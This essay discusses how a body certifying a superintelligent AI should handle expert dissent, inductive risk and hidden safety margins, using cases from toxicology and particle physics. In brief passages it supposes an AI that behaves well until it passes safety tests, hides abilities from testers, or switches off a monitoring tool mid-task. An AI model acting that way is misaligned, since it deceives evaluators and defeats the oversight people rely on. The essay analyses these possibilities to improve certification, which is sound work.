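Rudner argued that scientists make ethical judgments as scientists, and he compared two factory tests. People should want to be very sure that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient before accepting that claim, but they can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) traces the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel.

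Rudner's other example is much closer to superintelligence. He asked what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before the first atomic explosion, why they hadn't required a higher one, and whether anyone had consciously asked the question. A body that certifies a superintelligence would be in a similar position, since it would be accepting the hypothesis that the system is safe enough on behalf of everyone.

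Rudner's argument gives the certifying body a good reason to be strict, but no reason to think the danger is greater than the evidence suggests. On equally good evidence, a chemist might be 99% confident that a drug is safe and 99% confident that a batch of belt buckles is sound, yet release only the buckles. The chemist has set a higher decision threshold for the drug. Read this way, the argument doesn't support giving any expert's dissent extra weight in forming beliefs.

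### Reporting a probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) agrees that scientists who accept hypotheses have to make value judgments, and concludes that they should stop accepting hypotheses. He imagines a laboratory testing a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so whichever verdict the laboratory announces will be wrong for one of them. If the laboratory applied the stricter standard to both, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. If it reports only the probability that the batch is safe, each customer can decide whether to use the batch.

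A certifying body might also use its estimate to compare two systems, choose conditions for a certificate or decide how much more testing to pay for. A regulator in another country might apply a different threshold to the same estimate. If the body had raised the estimate because a catastrophe would be so bad, the figure would be wrong for all these purposes, and the people using it might not know.

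Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. People can be fairly confident of something without having decided exactly how confident they should be. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without saying how probable they are.

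The lack of such a theory is a problem for superintelligence because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate, and an honest expert may feel able to say only that the danger lies between 1% and 10%. If the form has room for only one number, that expert has to pick one and may well consider the consequences in doing so. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, because advisers have deep practical reasons for making value judgments. A form that accepts a range would remove some of the pressure to let consequences influence the estimate.

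Jeffrey also discussed a method that builds caution into the probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald had suggested that an experimenter who doesn't know the relevant probabilities should choose the *minimax* rule, the one with the smallest worst-case risk. Wald proved that, under fairly weak conditions, this amounts to assuming whatever probabilities would be worst for the experimenter. Jeffrey objected that two people with opposite interests would then have to assume opposite things about the same world, as if the facts depended on what each of them feared. He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes wise but said that nobody had explained when.

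A pessimist might reply that superintelligence is such a case because a superintelligent system, unlike nature, might understand the safety tests and behave well until it had passed them. But this is a claim about the system, and experts can estimate how likely it is. If good test results are weak evidence because the system could fake them, the estimate of danger should stay higher than it otherwise would, regardless of how bad the catastrophe would be.

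### The same slides, read three times

Jeffrey's solution works only if scientists can work out a probability without making value judgments. Douglas used studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant, to argue that they often can't. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given different doses of dioxin. Other pathologists later examined the same slides of the female rats' livers, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted very different numbers of rats with tumours.

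| Daily dose per kilogram of body weight | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 nanogram | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 nanograms | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 nanograms | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading used a new classification system meant to make the categories clearer, but they still disagreed so much that they had to vote. The published account described agreement by four of the seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after that reading.

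A pathologist has to classify a borderline slide as either cancerous or harmless. Calling every borderline slide cancerous will tend to make dioxin look more dangerous than it is and lead to needlessly strict rules, while calling them all harmless will tend to have the opposite effect. Regulators see only the totals, so they can't correct for the choice. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would help in many studies, because any bias would then affect every group of rats. It didn't fully work here, since the livers of rats given the two higher doses showed other damage that a pathologist would recognise.

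Douglas found the same problem in how scientists chose statistical tests and interpreted the results. Some scientists assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, while others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. The study had only 50 rats in each group, too few to detect a 1% increase in cancer, so it couldn't show which assumption was right. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

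Safety tests for AI would produce borderline cases as well. Suppose two evaluators read in the logs that a system switched off a monitoring tool while trying to finish a task. One might record attempted sabotage and the other a clumsy shortcut. If the certifying body reads only a summary listing three sabotage attempts in 1,000 tests, it is relying on someone's decision about how to classify such cases.

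Douglas is right that a body can't get rid of value judgments just by asking for numbers, but she limits what values may do. They can affect how much evidence a pathologist wants before calling a slide cancerous, but they are not evidence of cancer. She endorses Hempel's point that wanting something to be true is a bad argument for its truth. Dreading it is an equally bad argument. Inductive risk also doesn't always favour caution, since an evaluator who thought needless refusals were the worse mistake could use Douglas's reasoning to argue for less caution.

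The body can also make these judgments easier to see by having evaluators report borderline cases separately. It could then calculate the danger twice, first counting all of those cases as failures and then counting none. In the dioxin study, all three readings showed significantly more tumours at the two higher doses than in the undosed rats, so that finding doesn't depend on how anyone read the difficult slides. But the size of the increase does depend on it. At 10 nanograms, the increase was about 35 percentage points in the 1980 reading and 16 in the 1990 one. Someone still has to decide which cases are borderline, but less of the result then depends on that decision.

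### Precaution as a guide to belief

Martin Peterson had argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing actions. In *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?*, Peterson (2007) proposed using it to guide what decision makers should believe. Two of his principles bear on expert dissent. One is a preference for false positives, which here are warnings about systems that are in fact safe. The other, the *ecumenical principle*, is that a precautionary assessment should consider every expert's view, not only those of the most prominent or influential.

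The preference for false positives might mean that a body should declare a system dangerous on weaker evidence than it would need to declare it safe, which amounts to a strict threshold. It might instead mean that the body should think danger more probable than the evidence suggests, which needs further justification, such as a good track record of warnings. The European Environment Agency found that, in past cases, false alarms were rare compared with dangers that regulators had missed. If that pattern also held for AI, it would be a reason to give warnings more weight when estimating the danger, but that reason would rest on how often past warnings were right rather than on how much was at stake.

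In *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, Juzaszek (2025) defends a belief-guiding principle of the first kind. Juzaszek borrows an example from the philosopher Keith DeRose, in which a man drives past a bank on Friday and sees a long queue. He was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he says he knows the bank will be open tomorrow. In a second version, an important cheque will bounce unless he pays in his wages before Monday. He is just as confident, but he no longer says he knows, and he goes in to make sure.

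Juzaszek holds that high stakes change how much evidence a lawmaking body needs before it may hold a belief, but are not themselves evidence. The body needs more evidence when acting on a false belief would do great harm, and less when failing to accept a true one would do more harm. It might therefore need strong evidence to believe that a system is safe and much weaker evidence to believe that it is dangerous. Some critics of such views dislike the implication that a belief can become unjustified when the evidence hasn't changed. Whoever is right, the believer's confidence stays the same. A certifying body could similarly decline to say that it knows a system is safe while leaving its estimate of the danger at 0.5%.

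High stakes can also properly lead to a change of belief by giving people a reason to look for more evidence, as when the man went into the bank. A larger rat study would have reduced both kinds of error, though a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million. A large testing budget would be easy to justify for a superintelligence, and the results could then move the estimate up or down.

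The ecumenical principle protects optimists and pessimists equally. Peterson stated it as three rules. The body *must* believe a claim if and only if every expert believes it, *may* believe a claim if and only if at least some experts do, and *must not* believe a claim if and only if none do. If the two pessimists on the panel of nine believe that the system is dangerous and the other seven believe that it is safe enough, the body may believe either. It could also side with a single optimist against eight pessimists.

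Peterson stated the rules in terms of plain belief because he thought a combined probability would look more precise than it is. If one doctor gives a treatment a 30% chance of working and another gives it 90%, the average of 60% hides their disagreement and makes the evidence as a whole seem to favour the treatment.

A 2021 reply to Peterson pointed out that his second rule undermines the ecumenical principle. If the body may believe whatever some experts believe, it may believe what the most influential experts believe and ignore everyone else. Whichever side it takes, it also discards the evidence behind the other side's view. The reply proposed that the decision maker keep all the experts' probabilities without choosing among or averaging them. In the doctors' case, the decision maker's belief would then run from 30% to 90%.

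The nine panelists' estimates range from the optimist's 0.01% to the pessimists' 20%. This range represents the disagreement more honestly than an average of 4.8%, but it doesn't settle what the body should do. The reply mentions two possible decision rules without working out the details. One is to choose the action whose worst expected loss is smallest. If wrongful permission means a loss of 99 units and wrongful prohibition a loss of one, certifying has an expected loss of 19.8 units on the pessimists' figure, while refusing never has an expected loss above one. The body would therefore refuse, as it would on any panel where even one expert put the danger much above 1%. The other rule is to permit an action only if it is best on every expert's figures. Certifying is best on seven experts' figures and refusing is best on the other two, so this rule permits neither.

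The range also leaves out how many experts gave each figure. It would be the same if 600 experts, rather than six, had said 0.5%. A body could sensibly publish the range along with the individual estimates, but if it then acts on the highest estimate, the pessimists' influence comes from that decision rule, not from the principle that every view counts.

### Counting caution twice

Suppose a body considers wrongful permission 99 times as bad as wrongful prohibition. Under the threshold formula, it should certify only systems whose probability of being unsafe is below 1%. It could reach the same verdicts in a stranger way, by raising its estimate of the danger and using a 50% threshold. It would multiply the odds of danger (the probability that the system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe) by 99. For example, a 0.5% probability of danger means odds of 1 to 199. Multiplying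 by 99 gives odds of 99 to 199, or a probability of 33.2%. This is below 50%, so the body certifies.

The trouble starts when a body does both.

| Danger according to the evidence | After multiplying the odds by 99 | Original estimate, 1% threshold | Raised estimate, 50% threshold | Raised estimate, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66.9% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.5% | 33.2% | Certify | Certify | Refuse |
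| 0.1% | 9.0% | Certify | Certify | Refuse |
| 0.01% | 0.98% | Certify | Certify | Certify |

In the last column, the body acts as if wrongful permission were 99 × 99, or 9,801, times as bad as wrongful prohibition. Its real threshold is about 0.01%, a hundred times stricter than the one it announced. Some people would defend a ratio of 9,801 to 1, and a body that agrees with them can adopt that threshold openly, but one that has argued only for 99 to 1 has no justification for the extra factor of 99. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by 99 would be right if a test had produced a result 99 times as likely to come from an unsafe system as from a safe one, but this example includes no such result.

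Smaller adjustments have the same effect. Counting each pessimist three times raised the panel's average from 4.8% to 9.5%, which roughly doubled the odds. If the body had already chosen a 5% threshold because of the stakes and then reweighted the panel for the same reason, it would in effect be applying a threshold of about 2.5% to this panel.

A certifying body can also count caution twice by accident, because "dangerous" often combines a probability with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Two experts may agree on the probability of harm, but the one who tolerates less risk may call the system dangerous while the other calls it safe. If the body treats the more cautious expert's answer as evidence of a higher probability and then applies its own strict threshold, it counts the expert's caution in the estimate and its own in the decision.

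The word "safe" can mislead in the opposite direction. An expert who expects enormous medical benefits might put the danger at 10% and still call the system safe enough to launch. A body that took "safe enough" to mean a low probability would underestimate the danger.

It is better to ask each expert separately how probable a catastrophe is and how much risk would be acceptable, and to use only the first answer in the estimate. An expert who worries about underestimating the danger may still build a safety margin into that answer, so the certifying body should ask explicitly for a best estimate and ask for the uncertainty separately.

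### Safety margins that multiply

US regulators have long experience of safety margins hidden inside estimates. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described how the EPA assessed the cancer risk from chemicals. Its assessors usually gave the agency's leaders a single figure called a "plausible upper bound", which the real risk was very unlikely to exceed. In most cases the plausible lower bound was zero. The assessors reached the upper figure by making a cautious assumption at each step, such as that factories always ran at full capacity or that somebody spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. They also used results from the most sensitive strain of animal and counted benign tumours along with malignant ones.

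Each assumption can seem reasonable alone, but their effects multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessors double each one, the final estimate is 32 times too high. For a dry-cleaning chemical, decision analysts considered only two plausible values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

Estimates of danger from superintelligence often multiply several probabilities, because several things have to go wrong before there is a catastrophe. Suppose there are five, each with a 25% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The overall danger is about 0.1%, and a body with a 1% threshold would certify the system. If a cautious expert doubles each figure to 50%, the total is 3.1%, and the body would refuse. If an overconfident expert halves each figure, the total is 0.003%. Either expert might not notice that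 this changes the total by a factor of 32. There is often a good reason for a higher total, such as that a deceptive system might defeat several safeguards at once. But that reason belongs in the probabilities of the later steps, where other experts can check it, because a general safety margin would hide it.

Nichols and Zeckhauser thought regulators should use the average of the plausible estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be correct. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000, the weighted average is about two in 100,000. This is well below the upper bound but almost twice the most likely value, so a serious warning still counts even if it is probably wrong. People who think cancer is a worse way to die than a car crash can give cancer deaths more weight when they compare costs and benefits, but they shouldn't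 claim that cancer is more common than it is.

They took the same view of large disasters. They doubted that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, but said that even if they are, the probability of an accident should not be inflated. Human extinction is a harder case because it would also rule out future generations, but that loss should still be counted in the harm of wrongful permission, not in the probability.

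In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration argued that Congress might be wrong to think that risk assessors exaggerate. Whether the EPA's final figures were too high depends on facts about each chemical, and some cautious assumptions may have made up for dangers that the assessors had left out. The complaint about hidden margins applies either way, because policy makers can't tell whether a margin is too big or too small if they can't see it. More than 25 years after Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote, the Mercatus Center (2012), a free-market research centre, was still complaining that federal risk assessments contained policy choices that science could not settle.

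According to *Differing perspectives on the use of scientific evidence and the precautionary principle* (2003), the European Community applied the precautionary principle where the consequences were great and good data were lacking, while the United States built precautionary safety factors into the risk assessment itself. A certifying body that borrowed methods from both could easily apply caution twice, by taking its estimates from American-style assessments and its decision rule from Europe.

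Hidden margins can lead a regulator to choose the more dangerous option. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagined two chemicals, A and B, where A is twice as dangerous as B. If assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator might then ban B, and people would use more of A. The overestimate tends to be largest where the evidence is weakest, because uncertainty leaves room for cautious assumptions.

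Something similar nearly happened with leaded petrol. When the EPA proposed a tighter limit on lead in the 1980s, critics warned that refiners would replace it with benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated the danger from benzene by studying heavily exposed workers and extrapolating to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower. Its estimate for lead included only harms documented at or near the levels people encountered. The comparison therefore made benzene look worse than it should have. The EPA still tightened the limit in 1985 because lead was so much more harmful.

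A body deciding whether to launch a superintelligence or wait another year might mistakenly use an upper bound for the danger of launching, because that danger is very uncertain, but a best estimate for deaths from disease during the delay, because good statistics exist for them. An optimist could likewise inflate the danger that a rival will launch an unsafe system in the meantime, which is also uncertain. The body needs a best estimate of each danger before it can tell which choice is the cautious one.

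## How much each kind of dissent tells us

A certifying body that keeps the stakes out of its estimate still has to decide how much an expert's objection should change that estimate. The size of the change depends on how often the expert objects to unsafe systems and how often to safe ones. If the expert objects to both equally often, the objection doesn't help the body tell them apart, however sincere or distinguished the expert is.

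### What an objection does to the estimate

The *likelihood ratio* of an objection is how many times more probable the objection is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe. The body updates its estimate by multiplying the odds of danger by this ratio.

Suppose an expert objects to 90% of unsafe systems and 30% of safe ones. An objection is then three times as likely when a system is unsafe, so it triples the odds of danger. If the system had a 2% chance of being unsafe beforehand, the odds rise from 1:49 to 3:49, which is a probability of 5.8%. Out of 1,000 such systems, the expert objects to 18 of the 20 unsafe ones and 294 of the 980 safe ones, so only 18 of the 312 objections are correct. Most are false alarms because safe systems are so much more common.

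The table compares this expert with two others, starting from a 2% danger each time.

| Expert | Objects to unsafe systems | Objects to safe systems | Likelihood ratio | Danger after an objection | Danger if the expert doesn't object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent objector | 90% | 30% | 3 | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Constant objector | 100% | 100% | 1 | 2% | Never happens |
| Habitual optimist | 30% | 1% | 30 | 38% | 1.4% |

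The habitual optimist misses most unsafe systems, so a body that relied on this person alone would often certify dangerous systems. But a warning from the habitual optimist is much stronger evidence of danger than one from the frequent objector. The frequent objector's silence lowers the estimated risk much more than the optimist's does.

The same reasoning applies to complaints that the body is too strict. Suppose it certifies only systems with an estimated chance of being unsafe below 1%, so it refuses one at 2%. A habitual pessimist, who nearly always supports refusals, calls this one needlessly strict. If this expert makes that complaint about 30% of refusals of safe systems and 1% of refusals of unsafe ones, the complaint divides the odds of danger by 30, and the estimate falls to about 0.07%. The body should then certify the system. A habitual optimist who complains about 90% of refusals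 of safe systems and 30% of refusals of unsafe ones would divide the odds by only three, lowering the estimate to about 0.7%. That is also below the threshold, but only because the original estimate was close to it.

The optimist's surprising warning and the pessimist's surprising complaint change the odds by the same factor in opposite directions. The warning adds 36 percentage points to the estimate, but the complaint removes fewer than two, because the estimate starts at 2% and can't fall below zero. If the body had started at 50%, the warning would have raised the estimate to 97% and the complaint would have lowered it to 3%. The method doesn't favour pessimists, because the habitual optimist warns about only 16 systems in 1,000 and the estimate falls slightly each time this expert stays silent, so on average it remains at 2%.

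These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for superintelligence. A certifying body could measure how well its experts do on weaker systems in which a separate team had planted faults, although experts who are good at finding planted faults might still miss faults nobody had thought of. It would also need to know whether its experts make mistakes independently. Objections from two frequent objectors would raise the estimate to 15.5% if the two were independent, but if both were only reacting to the same alarming test report, the second objection might add nothing.

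Experts usually give reasons for their dissent, and these can matter more than how often they dissent. If an expert who always objects finds a line of code that lets the system disable its own off switch, other experts can check it. The certifying body should then consider how likely that code would be in a safe system and in an unsafe one, rather than how often this expert objects.

### Advisers who lean one way

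The value of a surprising objection is a familiar idea in political science. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Randall Calvert modelled decision-making with imperfect advice and found that a rational decision maker should sometimes prefer biased sources. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the model to three historical foreign policy decisions. When an adviser who usually favours a policy comes out against it, the leader learns of a danger that a neutral adviser's objection would not have revealed.

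Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, extended Calvert's model to advisers who choose their advice strategically. Suppose a project is worth 4 units to a policy maker, plus an amount the policy maker doesn't know, which is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. An adviser knows this amount but can say only "go ahead" or "stop". Each adviser also personally leans for or against the project and says "stop" whenever the project would be bad by the adviser's own standards.

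| Adviser's leaning | Says "stop" if the unknown amount is below | Project's average value to the policy maker after "stop" | Policy maker's response | Expected result with this adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in favour | −4 | −3 | Stops | 4.9 |
| Neutral | 0 | −1 | Stops | 4.5 |
| 3 against | 3 | 0.5 | Goes ahead anyway | 4.0 |

Without any advice, the policy maker would go ahead with the project and expect 4 units. An adviser who leans against it adds nothing, because this adviser says "stop" too readily. The most useful adviser leans exactly as the policy maker does.

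Calvert's argument supports giving extra weight to dissent from people who were not expected to dissent, whether they argue for or against certification. A certifying body therefore learns most from an adviser who shares its initial leaning, be it to certify or to refuse.

Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz (2020), in *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information*, reached a related result for independent sources, such as sensors or news outlets, that give yes-or-no reports. If every source has the same overall error rate, the best ones to consult are those that only ever err by reporting the less likely answer. When 98% of systems are safe, the best experts are those who sometimes raise false alarms but never miss a danger, so a single all-clear from one of them is enough to show that a system is safe.

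Suppose the body consults three experts, each wrong 10% of the time, and uses their reports in the best possible way. If the experts err equally in both directions, the body makes a mistake in 0.64% of cases, and most of these mistakes are wrongful permissions. If the experts' only errors are false alarms, the body makes a mistake in 0.10% of cases, and all of these mistakes are wrongful prohibitions. This result shows that habitual pessimists can be very useful to a body willing to believe them when they say a system is safe, although no real expert on superintelligence can promise never to miss a danger, especially if the system might deceive its testers.

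Choosing advisers by their leanings also has risks. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, found that people who prefer like-minded advisers tend to hear advice that reinforces their existing views, and that the resulting bias can become permanent if information takes money or effort to get. Experts might also cultivate a misleading reputation if they knew that surprising objections counted for more.

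### One flaw is enough

A claim that a system is safe means that it won't cause a catastrophe in any way. A pessimist can refute that claim by finding one real flaw, while an optimist who rules out most routes to catastrophe still hasn't established it. A specific, checkable warning therefore carries unusual weight. If someone can show that a system hides its abilities from testers, for example, hundreds of clean test results may count for little.

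In practice, certifying a superintelligence as safe means claiming only that the danger is below some threshold. A newly discovered route to catastrophe invalidates that claim only if it is probable enough to push the estimated risk over the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, a route with a 0.1% chance would change the result only if the previous estimate was already about 0.9%.

Optimists can also overturn a refusal by showing that the reason for it is mistaken. Suppose the general evidence puts the probability that a system is unsafe at 0.5%, but the system then produces a test result that is 20 times as likely from an unsafe system as from a safe one. The estimate rises to 9.1% and the body refuses to certify. An optimist discovers that a bug in the testing software would have produced the same result with any system. The result's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the estimate returns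 to 0.5% and the body should certify. This works only if the refusal depended on that test. If the body had five separate reasons for concern, the optimist would have to answer enough of them to bring the estimate below the threshold.

A pessimist can find a real flaw in a safety argument even when the system is safe. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a case from particle physics. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in New York State, might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A safety analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year, partly because similar collisions in space had not destroyed the stars. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. Observers can exist only where planets have survived,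 so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But after correcting for this, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit.

Ord and colleagues use such cases to argue that nobody should take a very low risk estimate at face value. The estimate assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

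*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The real risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as top journals do. The strange matter analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

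The correction could easily decide a certifying body's verdict. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the danger at 0.1%, but the body thinks there is a 10% chance that the case has a serious flaw, in which case the danger would be 20%. The overall danger is then about 2.1%, so a body with a 1% threshold should refuse before any pessimist has spoken. A pessimist who finds the flaw raises the estimate to 20%, but one who says only that the case might have a flaw adds nothing, because the body has already allowed for that.

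An optimist could lower the estimate by producing a second, independent argument for safety. If that argument also has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and the danger falls to about 0.3%. Physicists did something similar when critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider, the larger accelerator near Geneva, might create black holes. They argued that any such black holes would decay, that any that didn't decay would probably keep their electric charge, and that if stable, neutral ones could quickly consume the Earth, they would already have destroyed dense stars.

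Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument doesn't always raise the estimate of risk. It raises the estimate when the argument claims a tiny risk, because almost any other figure would be higher. If a pessimist's argument put the danger at 95%, the same 10% chance of a flaw would lower the estimate to 87.5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. The correction therefore matters most when a developer claims to have made the danger very small, as most applicants to a certifying body would.

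Ord and colleagues recommend having one team try to assess the risk objectively while a "red" team of devil's advocates tries to show that the danger is real. The red team's job is to object whether or not the danger is real, so the fact that it objects has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the certifying body can learn only from what the team finds.

### Interests and selection

An expert's interests can also make their verdict predictable. Bisphenol A is a chemical that acts like oestrogen in the body. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, report that 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that was particularly insensitive to oestrogen. A reassuring result from an industry study was therefore almost worthless as evidence,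 because every industry study gave one.

Pessimists have interests too. Ord and colleagues warn that people who model a risk tend to find what they hope for, which is safety if they support a project and danger if they are protesting against it. A researcher who has spent a career warning about AI could lose influence if a superintelligence proved safe. Developers usually have much more money at stake, but the body should look at how interests have affected the past judgments of experts on both sides.

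The people with the greatest stake in a system often know the most about it. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader who can consult a like-minded adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader can at first do better by dropping the like-minded adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. The leader should replace the informed adviser only when the bias becomes severe. A certifying body would have a similar reason to keep listening to the developer's engineers, and to take special notice if one of them warned against certifying the system.

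Bias can also come from who gets heard. If 100 habitual optimists each independently warn about 1% of safe systems, there is a 63% chance that at least one will warn about any given safe system. The headline "Leading AI optimist breaks ranks" would then be weak evidence, even though a warning from one optimist chosen in advance would raise the estimate from 2% to 38%. The body needs to know what the other optimists thought. If they had all seen the same evidence, the silence of about ten would cancel the warning.

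A developer whose system was refused could likewise search a large pool of cautious experts for one who thinks the refusal was too strict. The body can guard against both problems by choosing its experts before they see the system and recording every verdict, including those of experts who have no objection.

### When dissent does harm

Some philosophers have tried to identify dissent that does more harm than good. Biddle and Leuschner's main example is climate science. Two critics published what Biddle and Leuschner consider deeply flawed objections to the climate scientist Michael Mann's work, and in 2005 a US congressman demanded that Mann disclose his funding sources, computer code and research history. Such dissent can slow research by making scientists answer the same bad arguments repeatedly and making them afraid to study certain topics or state their conclusions firmly.

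Biddle and Leuschner don't think that motives alone make dissent harmful. Scientists often hope for a particular result, and the desire for fame or money can lead them to try a wider range of approaches. They propose instead that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to the growth of knowledge if it meets four conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
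2. The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
3. It avoids mistakes that would harm producers at the cost of more mistakes that would harm the public.
4. The two kinds of mistake mostly harm different people.

If the hypothesis is that a superintelligent system is dangerous, an optimist's dissent clearly meets the first condition. It may also meet the third, for example if a developer chose tests that were unlikely to find problems. The fourth is less clear, because a catastrophe would kill the developer's staff as well, and a needless refusal would harm patients who might have benefited from the system. A certifying body has to show separately that each piece of research meets the second, so even on Biddle and Leuschner's account it can't discount optimists as a class.

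The conditions are also one-sided. In *The Fight against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann objected that the conditions miss some clear cases of harmful dissent. Miller summarises their counterexamples in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* Denying that HIV causes AIDS and questioning the safety of childhood vaccines both go against drug companies' financial interests, so neither meets the third condition. Even climate denial is a mixed case, because it harms companies that sell alternative energy. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also pointed out that scientists may disagree about whether someone has broken a standard, as when one group sees a signal in data that another dismisses as noise.

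Biddle and Leuschner offered their conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so the counterexamples don't strictly refute them. But vaccine scares are warnings about danger, and a certifying body that used only these conditions would have no way to recognise a similar scare raised by pessimists about superintelligence.

Miller's own criteria for inappropriate dissent apply to pessimists and optimists alike. Dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, if it distributes the risks of error unfairly, or if it uses standards of evidence outside a workable range. A significance level of 4.6% or 6% would be as reasonable as the usual 5%, but a level of 45% would mean accepting results barely better than chance. Miller also rules out methods designed to avoid a particular result. In one experiment, almost all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified corn were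 dead after eight days. An industry researcher repeated it, stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybirds.

Only the last of Miller's conditions is directly relevant to how probable a danger is. An unfair distribution of risk may be a good reason not to act on someone's view, but it doesn't make the view less likely to be true. Miller disagrees, arguing that value judgments are so entangled with scientific claims that bad values lead to bad claims. This argument is more convincing when the values changed how someone did the research, as with the ladybirds, than when they affect only what happens if the conclusion is wrong.

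Miller's fairness condition is also hard to apply when the two sides disagree about which choice is dangerous. AIDS denialists thought the treatments caused the symptoms, so they considered it unfair to give patients the drugs. In such cases Miller recommends asking which side's view is best explained by knowledge. A consensus passes this test if its members share the same terms and basic assumptions, their evidence comes from several different methods, and they are socially diverse. For superintelligence, the certifying body would therefore have to judge who was probably right before deciding whose dissent was unfair.

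*On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2022) also criticises Biddle and Leuschner, and argues that hidden agendas and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to do harm. It attributes the harm instead to skewed science that is spread effectively to the public. A certifying body could look for skewed research on both sides by checking whether a safety test could have detected a problem, and whether an alarming demonstration would also have looked alarming if the system were harmless.

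### The record of false alarms

If past warnings had usually proved right and past reassurances wrong, pessimists might deserve extra weight in deciding what to believe. The European Environment Agency's evidence that false alarms are rare comes from *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators overreacted to an environmental or health risk.

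They then checked each claim against scientific reviews, using the definition of a false alarm in *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least 67% confidence that the risk wasn't there.

Only four of the 88 cases qualified. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. In the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only part of the risk, or reducing one danger would have increased another.

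The four false alarms were a US warning label on saccharin, a decision to plant extra corn in case of a crop disease, delays in allowing food irradiation, and the US swine flu campaign of 1976. The irradiation delays are the closest to refusing a safety certificate, since regulators held back a technology that could have reduced food poisoning.

The swine flu campaign also shows that ignoring an optimist can do harm. After an outbreak at an army base, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. One member of its advisory committee suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the minutes record no real discussion of this. The epidemic never came, and the campaign vaccinated about 40 million people and caused some deaths.

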